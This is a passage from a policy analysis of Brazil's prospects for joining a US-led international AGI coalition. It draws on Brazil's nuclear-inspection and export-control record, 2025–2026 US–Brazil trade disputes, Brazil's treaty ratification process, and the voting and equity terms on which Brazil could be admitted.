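Brazil has accepted these inspections under every president since. That is good evidence that it can let foreigners into sensitive sites over a long period, and that it will do so more readily when the other side opens its own. An AGI coalition would find this reciprocity hard to reproduce. Brazil and Argentina had similar programmes and similar secrets, but Brazil has no frontier AI laboratory to match those in the United States. Brazilian inspectors would need access to the project's data centres for the arrangement to feel mutual, which the founders might refuse for security reasons.

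### The covered centrifuges at Resende

Brazil has also limited what inspectors may see. Its commercial uranium enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, uses centrifuges that the navy developed. In 2004, before the plant opened, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors see behind them. The government said it was protecting a valuable Brazilian design from industrial spying. Some foreign analysts suspected that the panels hid technology of European origin.

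The IAEA needed to be sure that nobody could divert gas through hidden pipes, but it did not need to know how the rotors worked. Negotiations lasted until November 2004. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but gave inspectors a better view of the surrounding pipes, valves and connections, and the inspectors continued to measure the uranium going in and out. The plant opened in 2006. The US government had helped keep the dispute calm. On a visit in October 2004, Colin Powell, then secretary of state, said the United States was not worried about a Brazilian bomb.

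The inspections at Resende are a useful precedent for checking AI training. Inspectors could measure how many chips a Brazilian data centre had and how intensively it used them without reading a company's code or data. If the total computing stayed well below the frontier threshold, inspectors would not need to see more. This approach would work less well for judging whether a smaller AI model was dangerous. Uranium of a given enrichment is equally dangerous whoever made it, but two AI models trained with the same amount of computing can have very different abilities, so evaluators might have to test the model itself.

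### The Additional Protocol and unequal rules

Ordinary safeguards mainly verify the material and sites that a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme, partly at undeclared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors ask about uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research, visit more places at short notice, and take environmental samples outside declared sites. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but Brazil and Argentina have not signed it.

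Brazil argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) treats countries unequally. Five countries may keep nuclear weapons for now, and everyone else must renounce them. The five promised to negotiate disarmament but still have their arsenals, and they choose which of their civilian plants to open to the IAEA. Brazil long called the treaty discriminatory and joined only in 1998. In its 2008 national defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. Officials add that Brazil's constitution already bans non-peaceful nuclear activity and that two inspectorates already visit its plants.

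Critics reply that neither a constitution nor inspections of declared material would reveal a secret plant. Brazil also plans a nuclear-powered submarine, and its safeguards agreement allows special procedures for naval fuel, which inspectors cannot check in the usual way while the vessel is at sea. Brazil began discussing those procedures with the IAEA in 2022. The exporters' club described below accepted part of Brazil's position in 2011, when it agreed that a regional inspection system such as ABACC could, for the time being, substitute for the Additional Protocol when a member sells enrichment technology.

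MacAskill's coalition would repeat some of the inequality Brazil objects to, because it reserves the weights and kill switches for founders. But its training rules would be more equal than the NPT, because founders would also need the project's approval. Brazil would therefore probably accept a specific inspection duty that applied to everyone. It would be more likely to object if the project later lowered the training threshold and sent inspectors to many more Brazilian sites, while the founders disclosed nothing new about their own work.

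### Why weights are harder to guard than uranium

Nuclear inspection depends on the fact that material in one place is no longer in another. An AI inspectorate could use the same principle for chips but not for weights:

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can measure | Mass and degree of enrichment | Number, location and electricity use | Who has access, and how much data leaves the site |
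| Sign of diversion | Material is missing | Chips are missing, or electricity use does not match the records | Possibly none, because the original stays in place |
| Recovery | Sometimes possible | Sometimes possible | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |

Inspectors would also have less time to detect a theft of model weights than a diversion of uranium. The IAEA aims to discover within about a month whether a country has diverted highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for a bomb. The country would still need to turn the uranium into a weapon. A thief with a fast connection could copy the weights of a large model in minutes and run them on any suitable computers. Brazil's good record with ABACC is therefore relevant to whether it would let inspectors count chips and check for unapproved training. It is little evidence of whether Brazil could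 keep weights safe, because an inspector who arrives after a theft can only establish what went wrong.

### Joining the export-control regimes

Brazil's early record on restricted technology was poor. In the early 1980s it secretly supplied uranium to Iraq, and a retired Brazilian air force general, Hugo Piva, led a team of engineers working on missiles there until 1990. The United States and its allies restricted sales of rocket technology to Brazil because a rocket that launches satellites can also carry a warhead.

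Brazil changed its policy on sensitive exports in the 1990s. In October 1995 it adopted a law to control exports of sensitive goods and services and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of countries that limit the spread of missiles and their parts. In 1996 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which does the same for nuclear materials and equipment. Each group's members agree on a list of sensitive goods, and each country enforces it through its own law. Members also tell one another when they refuse a sale so that another member does not make it instead. Neither group has inspectors or can punish a member. No major breach by Brazil has become public since it joined.

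Brazil's government had criticized such clubs as cartels of the powerful, but it agreed to enforce their rules once it joined. This is encouraging for a coalition that wants Brazil to stop frontier chips from reaching the wrong buyers. But the missile regime covers particular goods and does not require members to cut off a whole country, and Brazil has continued to build satellites with China, which is not a member. The coalition's trade rules could require much more of Brazil if China were not in good standing. The Piva case also shows that export laws control engineers less easily than machines, and the same would apply to AI researchers.

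Brazil also learned from joining the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) that membership may bring less technology than it hopes for. The United States accepted Brazil into the regime but continued to withhold support for Brazil's satellite launcher. A Brazilian negotiator would therefore want the coalition's promises about chips in writing.

### American rockets at Alcântara

Alcântara, in the northeastern state of Maranhão, is one of the best places to launch a satellite because it is close to the equator, where Earth's rotation gives a rocket the biggest boost. But most satellites contain American parts, and the United States would not license their export to the site until Brazil had agreed to protect them under a technology safeguards agreement.

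Brazil and the United States signed a technology safeguards agreement for the Alcântara launch base in April 2000. It would have restricted parts of the base to people with American authorization and barred Brazil from spending its launch income on large rockets of its own. Left-wing deputies led by members of Lula's Workers' Party called it a surrender of sovereignty, and nationalists in the armed forces also disliked it. The agreement stalled in Congress, and the government that Lula formed in 2003 did not revive it.

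Brazil tried to develop the site with Ukraine instead. By 2014 it had spent R$477 million on a joint venture to launch Ukrainian rockets, according to Maltchik, and it withdrew the next year without a launch. De Paula (2026), in *Encapsulated by great powers*, blames pressure from the United States and Russia for undermining the project. Brazil did fund this partnership, which would have left it with a working launch site at home.

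The governments of Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro signed a new safeguards agreement in March 2019. The Americans kept control of access to their equipment, but the new text gave Brazil more freedom to spend launch income on its own space programme. Both houses of Brazil's Congress approved it by November. It is hard to say whether the improved wording mattered more than the change in politics, which had brought in a pro-American president and a more conservative Congress. Lula has kept the agreement since he returned to office in 2023, so it has survived the kind of change of government that the coalition's founders would worry about.

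Of these cases, Alcântara is the closest parallel to hosting the coalition's hardware in Brazil. It suggests that Brazil can accept a closed foreign area inside a national site, but that the first version of such a deal may fail and the second may take many years. However, an American rocket stays in Brazil under guard for only weeks, while a server holding model weights would stay for years, connected to a power supply and probably to a network. The base has also hosted few commercial launches, so the safeguards have had little practical testing.

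### The Artemis Accords

In June 2021 Brazil became the first Latin American country to sign the Artemis Accords, principles for exploring the Moon and beyond that the United States drew up with a few partners. Pontes, the former astronaut, signed as Bolsonaro's science minister. Lula's government has stayed in the accords while continuing to work with China on satellites. Da Vinha describes Brazil's active non-alignment in space as hedging between the two powers.

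By signing the Accords, Brazil showed that it will join a US-led group whose rules it did not write. The Accords are not legally binding, though, and do not require signatories to pay dues, admit inspectors or limit their cooperation with China. Brazil's signature therefore makes its endorsement of a coalition's principles more plausible, but is weak evidence that it would accept the coalition's obligations.

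## Whether Washington would invite Brazil and Brasília would accept

Brazil could join an AGI coalition only if the US government was willing to admit it, Brazil's president signed the treaty, and Brazil's Congress approved it. Progress on one of these steps is weak evidence of progress on the others. If, for illustration, each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had succeeded, Brazil would have a one-in-eight chance of joining.

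Washington could keep Brazil out, even though MacAskill's design is open to every country and the founders would need a supermajority to reject a willing candidate. Washington would negotiate the treaty before that rule existed, and could insist on a veto. It would also still control exports of American chips.

### American policy towards Brazil since 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted the world into three groups for the export of AI chips. Eighteen partners could buy almost freely, including all eight countries that MacAskill proposes as founders alongside the United States. Brazil was in the middle group, along with most of the world. Without special authorization, each country in that group could import up to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027. The planned Macaíba supercomputer would have used about 15 per cent of that,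 so the limit would have mattered more to foreign companies building large data centres in Brazil. The rule also restricted the export of the most capable closed models' weights to the middle group.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Brazil's place in it is weak evidence about the country's prospects now. India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were in the same group, and all five later joined Pax Silica.

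Relations deteriorated in July 2025, when Donald Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods and demanded an end to the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. According to The Star's *Trump administration proposes 25% tariff to punish Brazil over trade practices* (2026), 40 of the 50 percentage points were punishment for that prosecution. The same month, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into Brazilian trade practices, and the Treasury sanctioned Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who presided over Bolsonaro's trial. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Moraes of censorship, arbitrary detentions and politicized prosecutions, according to Exame's *Governo Trump discutiu novas sanções contra Alexandre de Moraes, diz FT* (2026). The trial ended in a 27-year sentence for Bolsonaro.

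Most of these measures had ended by the following February. The United States exempted some farm products from the tariff in November 2025 and lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December, after Trump and Lula had met and spoken by telephone. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariff because the emergency powers Trump had used did not authorize it.

The investigation continued, however, and led to a new 25 per cent tariff in July 2026. USTR's *Fact Sheet* lists reasons including Brazil's tariff on American ethanol, illegal deforestation, and favourable treatment of Pix, the Brazilian central bank's instant payment system. It also objects to secret court orders to X, Meta and Google and to the courts' shutdown of a site, evidently X.

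| Measure | Washington's stated reason | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on AI chips, January 2025 | Protecting advanced AI technology | Over; the administration abandoned it in May 2025 |
| 50% tariff, July 2025 | Mainly the prosecution of Bolsonaro | Over; the Supreme Court struck it down in February 2026 |
| Sanctions on Moraes, July 2025 | Censorship, arbitrary detention, politicized prosecutions | Over since December 2025, but US officials discussed new ones in August 2026 |
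| 25% tariff, July 2026 | Digital trade, Pix, ethanol, deforestation and other practices | In force, with exemptions for beef, aircraft and other goods |
| 12.5% tariff, July 2026 | Forced labour in supply chains, in an investigation of dozens of countries | In force |
| 10% duty on aircraft and a new sugar duty, November 2026 | No progress on the complaints behind the 25% tariff | Proposed; hearing on 14 January 2027 |

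The present dispute is in one respect easier to settle than the one in 2025, because the government can bargain over ethanol, whereas no Brazilian president could lawfully have ended Bolsonaro's trial. But the new tariffs have a firmer legal basis, so Brazil has less reason to hope that American judges will remove them. Lula still cannot resolve the complaint about court orders by himself.

Diplomatic relations reached a low in August 2026. By then Washington had revoked the Brazilian ambassador's visa, and Brazil had refused entry to American envoys because it suspected them of planning to interfere in the election, according to Veja's *EUA consideram impor Lei Magnitsky contra Alexandre de Moraes de novo*. *Trump administration weighs restoring sanctions on Brazilian Supreme Court justice* (Gungor, 2026) reports that American officials told the Financial Times their concerns about Justice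 Alexandre de Moraes "never went away". But on 21 August Lula and Trump agreed to set up a trade working group, and two Brazilian ministers met the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on 31 August and 30 September.

The talks have not produced an agreement. On 24 November Brazil asked the World Trade Organization for a panel to examine the July tariffs, and the United States blocked the request the same day, according to Cyprus Mail's *US proposes higher tariffs on Brazil imports, including 10% duty on aircraft* (2026). The next day USTR proposed the duties on aircraft and sugar, saying they would give it more leverage. Brazil's government called the proposal unacceptable. It says Washington has still not sent the promised terms of reference for a trade agreement, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *Brasil rejeita tarifas dos EUA sobre aeronaves e açúcar*.

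An administration that wants more leverage over Brazil is unlikely to invite it into a project whose members share sensitive technology. That can change quickly, as it did for India. In August 2025 the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent. The two governments announced a trade deal the following February, and India joined Pax Silica later that month. Washington has long cultivated India as a counterweight to China and cannot expect Brazil to play that role, but India's case suggests that Brazil would need a trade settlement before it received an invitation.

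Trump's term ends in January 2029 and Lula's new term in January 2031, so Lula would overlap with the next American president for two years. If Washington's hostility is mainly personal and ideological, it would be most likely to fade then.

### The minerals offer as a test of acceptance

Washington has already asked Brazil to join a bloc meant to reduce dependence on China, though for critical minerals rather than AI. It presented the plan to dozens of governments on 4 February 2026. Members would set reference prices and price floors so that cheap Chinese supplies could not put mines elsewhere out of business.

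Reports differ on whether Brazil was invited to join an international critical minerals bloc. O Liberal's *Trump convida Brasil para integrar bloco internacional de minerais críticos* says it was and that American officials confirmed this. A Brazilian government source said that no formal invitation had arrived by 6 February, according to Brasil 247's *Itamaraty avalia riscos e oportunidades em acordo de minerais críticos* (2026). Both could be true, since Brazilian diplomats attended the meeting and Washington may have considered an offer to everyone there a sufficient invitation.

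Lula's office decided against joining within days. According to *Governo reage bem à promessa dos EUA de investir em processamento* (2026), it regarded the bloc as a way to tie up Brazil's reserves and preferred to bring refining to Brazil through separate, non-exclusive agreements with several countries. Officials objected to the bloc's conditions but were open to American funding. The same report says they welcomed a State Department suggestion on 11 February that the United States might finance refining in Brazil.

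Washington also sent Brazil a draft bilateral memorandum that month. A source told Reuters that it seemed to be a copy of a proposal to another country and still had that country's name in it, according to El Economista's *EU busca pacto con Brasil sobre minerales críticos y firma un acuerdo* (2026). The Americans later corrected the mistake. In March, Brazilian federal officials pulled out of an American minerals forum in São Paulo amid a row over a US official who had asked to visit Bolsonaro in prison. The United States then signed an agreement with the state of Goiás, whose governor, Ronaldo Caiado, opposes Lula. The Straits Times' *US hosts critical minerals event in Brazil amid diplomatic strains* quotes a Brazilian official who saw this as an attempt to bypass the federal government.

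Brazil may never have replied to the memorandum. In March Gabriel Escobar, the head of the US embassy, said there had been preliminary talks and that he was still waiting. In August Matthew Lowe, the embassy's economic counsellor, told a mining fair that Brazil had not answered the February draft or a years-old invitation to join the Minerals Security Partnership, a US-led group that coordinates investment. Lowe expected to wait until after the October election, according to Guancha, a Chinese news site relaying the South China Morning Post.

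Lula was blunter on 17 September, when he told a radio station that he had rejected an American proposal without discussing it, because it was "unacceptable for a country to have priority over our nation's mineral wealth", according to Xinhua's *Brazil's Lula rejects U.S. critical minerals proposal* (2026). The proposal would reportedly have given American companies priority and required advance notice when strategic mineral assets were for sale. Xinhua dates it to 2025, so Lula may have been describing an earlier document than the February draft. He also spoke 17 days before the first round of the election, when refusing Washington could win votes. No later reply to the February draft appears to be public.

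Brasília has given three main reasons for holding back: other countries should not have priority over Brazilian resources, Brazil should be free to deal with everyone, and more of the industry should be in Brazil. The mining industry also fears China. Luiz Maurício Azevedo, board chair of an association of mining companies, warned that a deal on rare earths would be no use if it endangered Brazil's iron ore exports, whose largest buyer is China.

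The second reason would apply more strongly to an AGI coalition. The minerals bloc would have favoured some buyers, but the coalition's members would have to stop all AI-related trade with countries not in good standing. Lula also wants a Brazilian AI, and he might regard a training ban as another claim to priority.

Brazil would be in a weaker position to refuse on AI than on minerals, though. It owns the minerals, several powers want them, and it loses little by waiting. In frontier AI it is a buyer, and the main sellers are American and Chinese companies. If a coalition withheld chips from outsiders, Brazil could lose access to them by not responding. The minerals case therefore suggests that Lula would reject a standard text drafted in Washington, but it is weaker evidence that he would reject one he had helped negotiate.

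### What Washington obtained without an agreement

While the governments failed to agree, American companies bought much of what Washington wanted. USA Rare Earth completed its purchase of Serra Verde, the rare-earth mine in Goiás, on 3 September, in a deal it had valued at $2.8 billion. In October the mine began commercial shipments to a buyer that is financed by the US government and has a 15-year contract for all first-phase output, according to Último Segundo's *Mineradora Serra Verde inicia entrega de terras raras aos EUA* (2026).

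In a war or a related emergency, the contracts also let the Pentagon restrict the sale of products it designates as strategic, in return for fair market compensation. The Pentagon must approve certain changes of ownership, and any new non-American directors, at the Swiss company that sells the mine's output, according to Veja's *Pentágono pode vetar vendas de terras raras de Serra Verde*. Yet the Brazilian government did not require a review of the agreement beforehand, according to Machado da Costa (2026), in *Governo brasileiro não exigiu análise prévia de acordo estratégico de terras raras*.

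This may change, because on 16 September Lula signed a law creating a national minerals policy and a council attached to his office to promote processing in Brazil. But private deals have continued. On 1 December an Australian company, St George Mining, agreed to supply rare earths to an American refiner, starting in 2029, from a mine it has yet to build in Minas Gerais.

Brazil's government rejects American priority in public but has tolerated a good deal of it in private contracts, whether by choice or because it lacked the means to intervene. Washington therefore has less need to offer Brazil a place in a coalition to get its minerals. Private contracts would also work for selling access to AI models, but not for enforcing the coalition's rules, because no company can promise that Brazil will ban frontier training or admit inspectors.

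### How Brazil ratifies a treaty

Under Brazil's constitution, the president concludes treaties, but Congress must approve any that impose serious burdens on the country. A treaty with dues, inspections and limits on trade would certainly qualify. The procedure has six steps:

1. The president, or someone acting for the president, signs the treaty.
2. The president sends it to Congress. There is no deadline for doing so.
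3. The Chamber of Deputies examines it in committee and votes.
4. The Senate does the same.
5. If both houses agree, the president of the Senate issues a legislative decree, which the country's president cannot veto.
6. The president ratifies the treaty and publishes a decree that gives it force inside Brazil. Congress's approval permits this step but does not compel it.

Each house can approve the treaty by a simple majority if more than half its members are present, so the votes of 129 of the 513 deputies and 21 of the 81 senators could be enough. If a clause conflicted with the constitution, for example by barring people the AI had harmed from suing in Brazilian courts, Brazil would first have to amend the constitution. An amendment must pass two votes in each house, with at least 308 deputies and 49 senators in favour each time.

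An agreement to join the coalition would be at greater risk of delay than of defeat in Brazil's Congress. Both houses approved the 2019 Alcântara agreement in eight months. Congress also approved the treaty with the European Southern Observatory, but no president ratified it.

MacAskill's plan would also require Brazil to complete the approval procedure twice, once for the interim treaty and once for its replacement. Later changes could need approval too, because when Brazil's Congress approves a treaty, it usually reserves the right to vote on revisions that add serious burdens. It might consider a much lower training threshold to be such a revision.

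### The Congress elected in 2026

Lula beat Flávio Bolsonaro, Jair's son, in the second round on 25 October with 51.79 per cent of the valid votes, according to Último Segundo (2026). The margin was about 4.4 million votes. Trump had supported Flávio Bolsonaro, according to Enikos, a Greek news site.

The new Congress, which takes office in February 2027, will be further to the right. The Bolsonaros' Liberal Party (PL) will have 28 senators and 121 deputies, the largest group in each house, according to Exame (2026). Lula's Workers' Party will have nine senators, and its three-party federation will have 88 deputies. Many of the PL's allies belong to two other groups, União Progressista and Republicanos. If all three groups voted together, they would have 249 deputies, eight short of a majority in the Chamber.

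This Congress would probably be more receptive to a US-led project than a left-controlled Congress would be. The PL admires Trump, and a conservative Congress approved the Alcântara agreement. If Lula submitted the treaty, he could also bring over part of the left.

But the PL's sympathy would have limits. In April 2025, as Trump prepared new tariffs, Congress passed a law that lets Brazil retaliate against foreign trade measures. The Senate vote was 70 to 0, so Bolsonaro's allies supported it too. Lula's government began the process of using the law against the United States in August 2026. The PL might also oppose membership to deny Lula a diplomatic success, or because it objects to an international body restricting what Brazilian companies may build. Its attitude would depend partly on who was US president, because admiration for Trump would not automatically extend to a Democratic successor.

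China would divide the right. Many conservative politicians distrust Beijing and could leave the WAICO agreement in a committee indefinitely. But farm interests are powerful in the same parties, and China is the main buyer of Brazilian soybeans. The cross-party farm caucus claimed more than half of the outgoing Congress as members. It would have little reason to oppose a treaty on training AI, but strong reasons to oppose trade rules that invited Chinese retaliation. Ratification would therefore depend more on the coalition's position on China than on its American leadership.

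### What a new president could undo in 2031

The next president will take office in January 2031, and the narrow result of 2026 suggests that either camp could win. A president who disliked the coalition could not easily withdraw Brazil unilaterally, because the STF held in 2023 that, from then on, a president needs Congress's consent to leave a treaty that Congress approved.

That ruling protects Brazil's formal membership better than its cooperation. Presidents draw up the budget, choose the country's representatives and direct the agencies that would receive inspectors, so a hostile president could leave Brazil a member in name only. Brazil's membership of UNASUR, a union of South American states, has already changed with the presidency. Jair Bolsonaro took the country out in 2019, and Lula took it back in 2023.

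A right-wing president would be more likely to leave WAICO than to leave a US-led coalition. The risk for the coalition's founders would be greater if a left-wing candidate won after a dispute with Washington, or if the treaty was still awaiting ratification when power changed hands. If Brazil signed in 2029, it would have less than two years to ratify the treaty under Lula.

### An approach from Europe, Canada or Japan

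Brasília might be more receptive to other founders than to Washington. Germany and Japan have campaigned with Brazil and India since 2004 for permanent seats on the UN Security Council, so they understand from experience why Brazil wants a voice in international bodies. Canada resumed trade talks with Mercosur in 2025.

The best evidence is the trade agreement that the European Union and Mercosur signed on 17 January 2026. Brazil's mines minister, Alexandre Silveira, writing in Exame, says it covers 720 million people. Silveira (2026) quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as saying that the two sides were moving towards an agreement on lithium, nickel and rare earths. She warned that minerals were becoming tools of coercion, a concern Lula shares. Silveira's condition was that foreign companies share their knowledge, for example by training Brazilian engineers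 abroad.

Brazil has therefore shown that it will accept detailed obligations to rich democracies. But it negotiated this agreement with its neighbours and did not have to reduce its trade with China, and an AGI treaty might offer neither advantage. The agreement also took more than 25 years to reach. Within days of the signing, the European Parliament asked the EU's highest court to review it, although the EU can apply the trade provisions provisionally in the meantime.

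A friendlier intermediary would not remove the disagreement over China. Officials from France, Canada, Australia and Britain appeared with Lowe at the August mining fair, and Guancha reports that they all described plans to weaken China's hold on mineral processing. But they avoided naming China, and the French representative said Brazil had the energy, workers and permits needed to process minerals itself.

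Within a US-led coalition, these countries could include Brazil in the drafting and deny Washington the supermajority it would need to reject Brazil later, but they could not make Washington license American chips. If they built a project without the United States, Brazil would not need an American invitation, and Lula would find membership easier to defend. However, the project would have less computing power and so less to offer.

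### Signs to watch

Getting an invitation is, for now, the hardest of the three steps. Whether Brazil accepts depends heavily on the terms, and ratification looks achievable if Lula signs early and the trade rules spare China. The first useful evidence will come from the tariff hearing on 14 January 2027 and the decision that follows it.

| Hurdle | Signs that it is falling | Signs that it is rising |
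|---|---|---|
| Invitation | USTR sends the promised terms of reference or drops the aircraft duty; Washington asks Brazil to sign the *Pax Silica Declaration* | Washington sanctions Moraes again; a new chip rule treats Brazil worse than Argentina or Chile |
| Acceptance | Brazil answers the February draft with a counterproposal; it signs a minerals agreement with the EU or the United States that includes processing in Brazil | Lula rejects revised terms now that the election is over; Brazil ratifies the WAICO agreement while American drafts go unanswered |
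| Ratification | Leaders of the PL and the Workers' Party both endorse the treaty; Congress approves another technology agreement with the United States within a year | The farm caucus opposes the trade rules; Lula signs but does not send the text to Congress; the 2030 campaign begins before the Senate has voted |

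## Terms on which Brazil could be admitted

If Washington became willing to invite Brazil, the founders would have to decide what to offer. They could make Brazil a founding member, let it buy into the project as a non-founder, or leave it outside in good standing. They could also give it a limited job that MacAskill's design does not provide for, such as testing models or helping to distribute benefits. The value of each offer to Brazil depends largely on how the project counts votes.

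### How the votes divide

In his Forethought note, MacAskill proposes giving the United States 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. He reserves another 10 per cent for countries in good standing and would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to countries and companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would get no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, including when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and whether a country is in good standing.

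If the nine founders agree, they have 52 + 15 = 67 per cent, just over the 66.67 per cent they need. All other countries together could have at most 33 per cent, just short of the share needed to block a decision, so Brazil could not stop anything the founders agreed on, even if every other country bought in and voted with it. The United States could block any major decision by itself.

Brazil's vote would therefore matter only when the founders disagreed. Their margin is a third of a percentage point, so one dissenter would leave them short. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent equally, at 1.875 per cent each, and one voted no, the other founders would have about 65.1 per cent and would need another 1.54 points. Brazil could provide those alone only if it owned at least that much. With a smaller stake, it would have to act with other countries, and the founders could look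 for a partner that asked for less in return.

The list of major decisions does not include changing the threshold for frontier training, which matters to Brazil. If this counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could lower the threshold on its own and bring Brazil's own computers under the ban.

### What Brazil would get free and what it would have to buy

MacAskill would divide half of the reserved equity equally among countries in good standing and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, and Brazil had 213 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, its free share in percentage points would be

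5/193 + 5 × (213/8,200) ≈ 0.026 + 0.130 ≈ 0.16.

Brazil's share would rise from 0.16 per cent to about 0.19 per cent if China and Russia did not qualify. If the project made a profit of 100 billion dollars a year (an invented figure), the 0.16 per cent share would bring Brazil about 160 million dollars a year, or less than a dollar per Brazilian.

A seat on the governing board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the whole project cost that much and sold its equity at cost, a seat would require more than 10 billion dollars (R$52 billion at R$5.20 to the dollar, roughly the rate in August 2026). Brazil's entire national AI plan is worth between 4 and 5 billion dollars. It is unclear from the note whether the free share counts towards the threshold; if it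 does, the price would fall to about 8.4 billion dollars. MacAskill also mentions a 10 trillion dollar project, in which a seat would cost ten times as much.

Brazil became a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank based in Beijing, and obtained loans from it without paying for much of a vote. It signed up in 2015 as the only South American founding member, according to Jia (2020), in *Brazil Joins Asia Infrastructure Investment Bank as Founding Member*. LatinNews reported that Brazil pledged 3.18 billion dollars but cut this to 5 million before its Congress ratified the agreement in 2020, citing a shortage of public money. The Rio Times says the smaller sum bought 50 shares, the minimum possible. AIIB (2024) still describes Brazil as a founding member and reports that the bank had approved 350 million dollars for projects there.

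Brazil behaved differently at the New Development Bank, which the original BRICS countries set up as equals. It subscribed 10 billion dollars, the same nominal sum as a seat on the coalition's board, and holds 18.76 per cent, according to the New Development Bank's *Capital Structure & Subscription*. But the founders had to pay only a fifth of their capital in cash. The rest is callable, meaning the bank can demand it if necessary. Baria (2021), citing the newspaper Valor Econômico, reported that Brazil had missed a payment of 292 million dollars because the government had not budgeted for it, and that the bank was to reduce Brazil's share by close to 3 per cent until it paid. All five founders have since paid their cash contributions in full.

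Brazil's contribution to the New Development Bank, though paid late, is better evidence of its willingness to pay than its unpaid bills in astronomy and space. It also shows how poor the coalition's offer would look to Brazil's government. Brazil got an equal vote among the bank's five founders for 2 billion dollars in cash and a promise of 8 billion more. The same commitment to a trillion-dollar AGI project would buy about 1 percent of the votes.

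### An ambiguity that could give Washington full control

The note does not specify whether the reserved equity carries votes. Votes are supposed to follow equity, which suggests it does. But the draft treaty suggests otherwise, because it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members and offers outsiders only a fraction of the profits. The note also does not explain what happens to the votes on equity that companies buy or that remains unsold. If the project counts only the votes that countries can cast, the American share of votes rises sharply.

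| Equity that carries votes | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, with countries buying the full 23% | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Founders' and purchased equity, with countries buying the full 23% | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Founders' and reserved equity, with the 23% unsold or in company hands | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Founders' equity only | 77.6% | 100% |

In the last two cases, the United States would have at least two-thirds of the votes and could make even major decisions alone. This would happen whenever voting equity was 78 per cent of the total or less, because 52 is two-thirds of 78. The project would probably start in that position, since it plans to sell the 23 per cent in stages.

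MacAskill seems not to intend this. His summary gives the United States 52 per cent of both the votes and the equity, and *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a related research note, favours fixed voting power for each country. He also proposes that major decisions require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but this condition is in his description of the project and not in the draft treaty. Before paying for any votes, Brazil should ask the founders to write both fixed voting power and the two-thirds rule into the treaty.

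### The four offers compared

The table assumes a trillion-dollar project, an equal split of the smaller founders' equity, and no votes for reserved equity. The legitimacy gains are judgements, because nobody has measured them.

| Offer | Votes | Access to weights | Cost to Brazil | Security exposure | Likely legitimacy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding membership | About 1.7%, plus one of ten founders' consents | An encrypted part | About $16.7 billion | High, especially if Brazil hosts hardware | Largest, if Brazil helps to write the treaty |
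| Purchased membership | In proportion to the stake; a board seat above 1% | None | Over $10 billion for a seat; far less for a token stake | Moderate: chips and board papers | Moderate with a seat, small without one |
| Good standing | None | None | Inspections and paid access to models | Low | Small |
| Testing or benefit sharing | None | None; supervised use of models | Perhaps $50 million a year for a serious testing centre | Low to moderate | Small to moderate, if the project has to answer Brazil's findings |

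#### Founding membership

Brazil could become the tenth founder if the eight smaller founders shared their 15 per cent with it, leaving each of the nine with 1.67 per cent. A major decision would need two-thirds of the equity and the agreement of seven of the ten founders. The founders' count would give Brazil more influence than any stake it could afford to buy. If each of the other nine founders were equally likely to vote yes or no, Brazil would decide that count in 84 of 512 possible cases, or about one in six, although real governments do not vote at random.

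Founders would also hold parts of the encrypted weights. Under MacAskill's proposal, the project could decrypt them only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. The project could enforce this rule with Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method of splitting a digital key. To require seven of ten holders, it would hide the key in a curve whose equation has seven unknown numbers and give each founder one point on the curve. Any seven founders could combine their points to work out the curve and recover the key, but six could learn nothing about the key, so a spy who stole Brazil's part would need six more.

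Giving Brazil part of the key to the encrypted model weights would be much safer than giving it a data centre. Encryption protects stored weights, but the project has to decrypt them to run a model, and a thief could attack the computers that do this. The draft treaty does not require every founder to host such computers. Kill switches are another risk, because if any one founder could shut down a data centre, a foreign government could try to pressure or deceive Brazil into doing it.

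Adding founders would also raise the chance of a leak. Suppose each of the nine original founders had a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. Adding Brazil with a 5 per cent chance would raise it to about 21 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the founders should compare Brazil's extra risk with the risk they have already accepted.

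#### Purchased membership

Brazil's main reason to buy in would be access to frontier chips, which any member may buy. A token stake would therefore be the best bargain, as it was at the AIIB. But it would give Brazil no board seat and very few votes, and the rest of Latin America could reasonably conclude that Brazil had joined for the chips. A full seat would be more respectable but much more expensive, and the founders could still outvote Brazil whenever they agreed.

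#### Good standing

Accepting the limit on training runs would barely constrain Brazil, because it has no plans for a run above the threshold. Its consent would show that a large democracy considered the limit tolerable, but not that it endorsed the coalition's right to govern AI. Brazil would mainly lose the right to buy frontier chips, but the founders could offset this with a quota, perhaps as generous as the one in the Biden administration's abandoned export rule.

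#### Testing and benefit sharing

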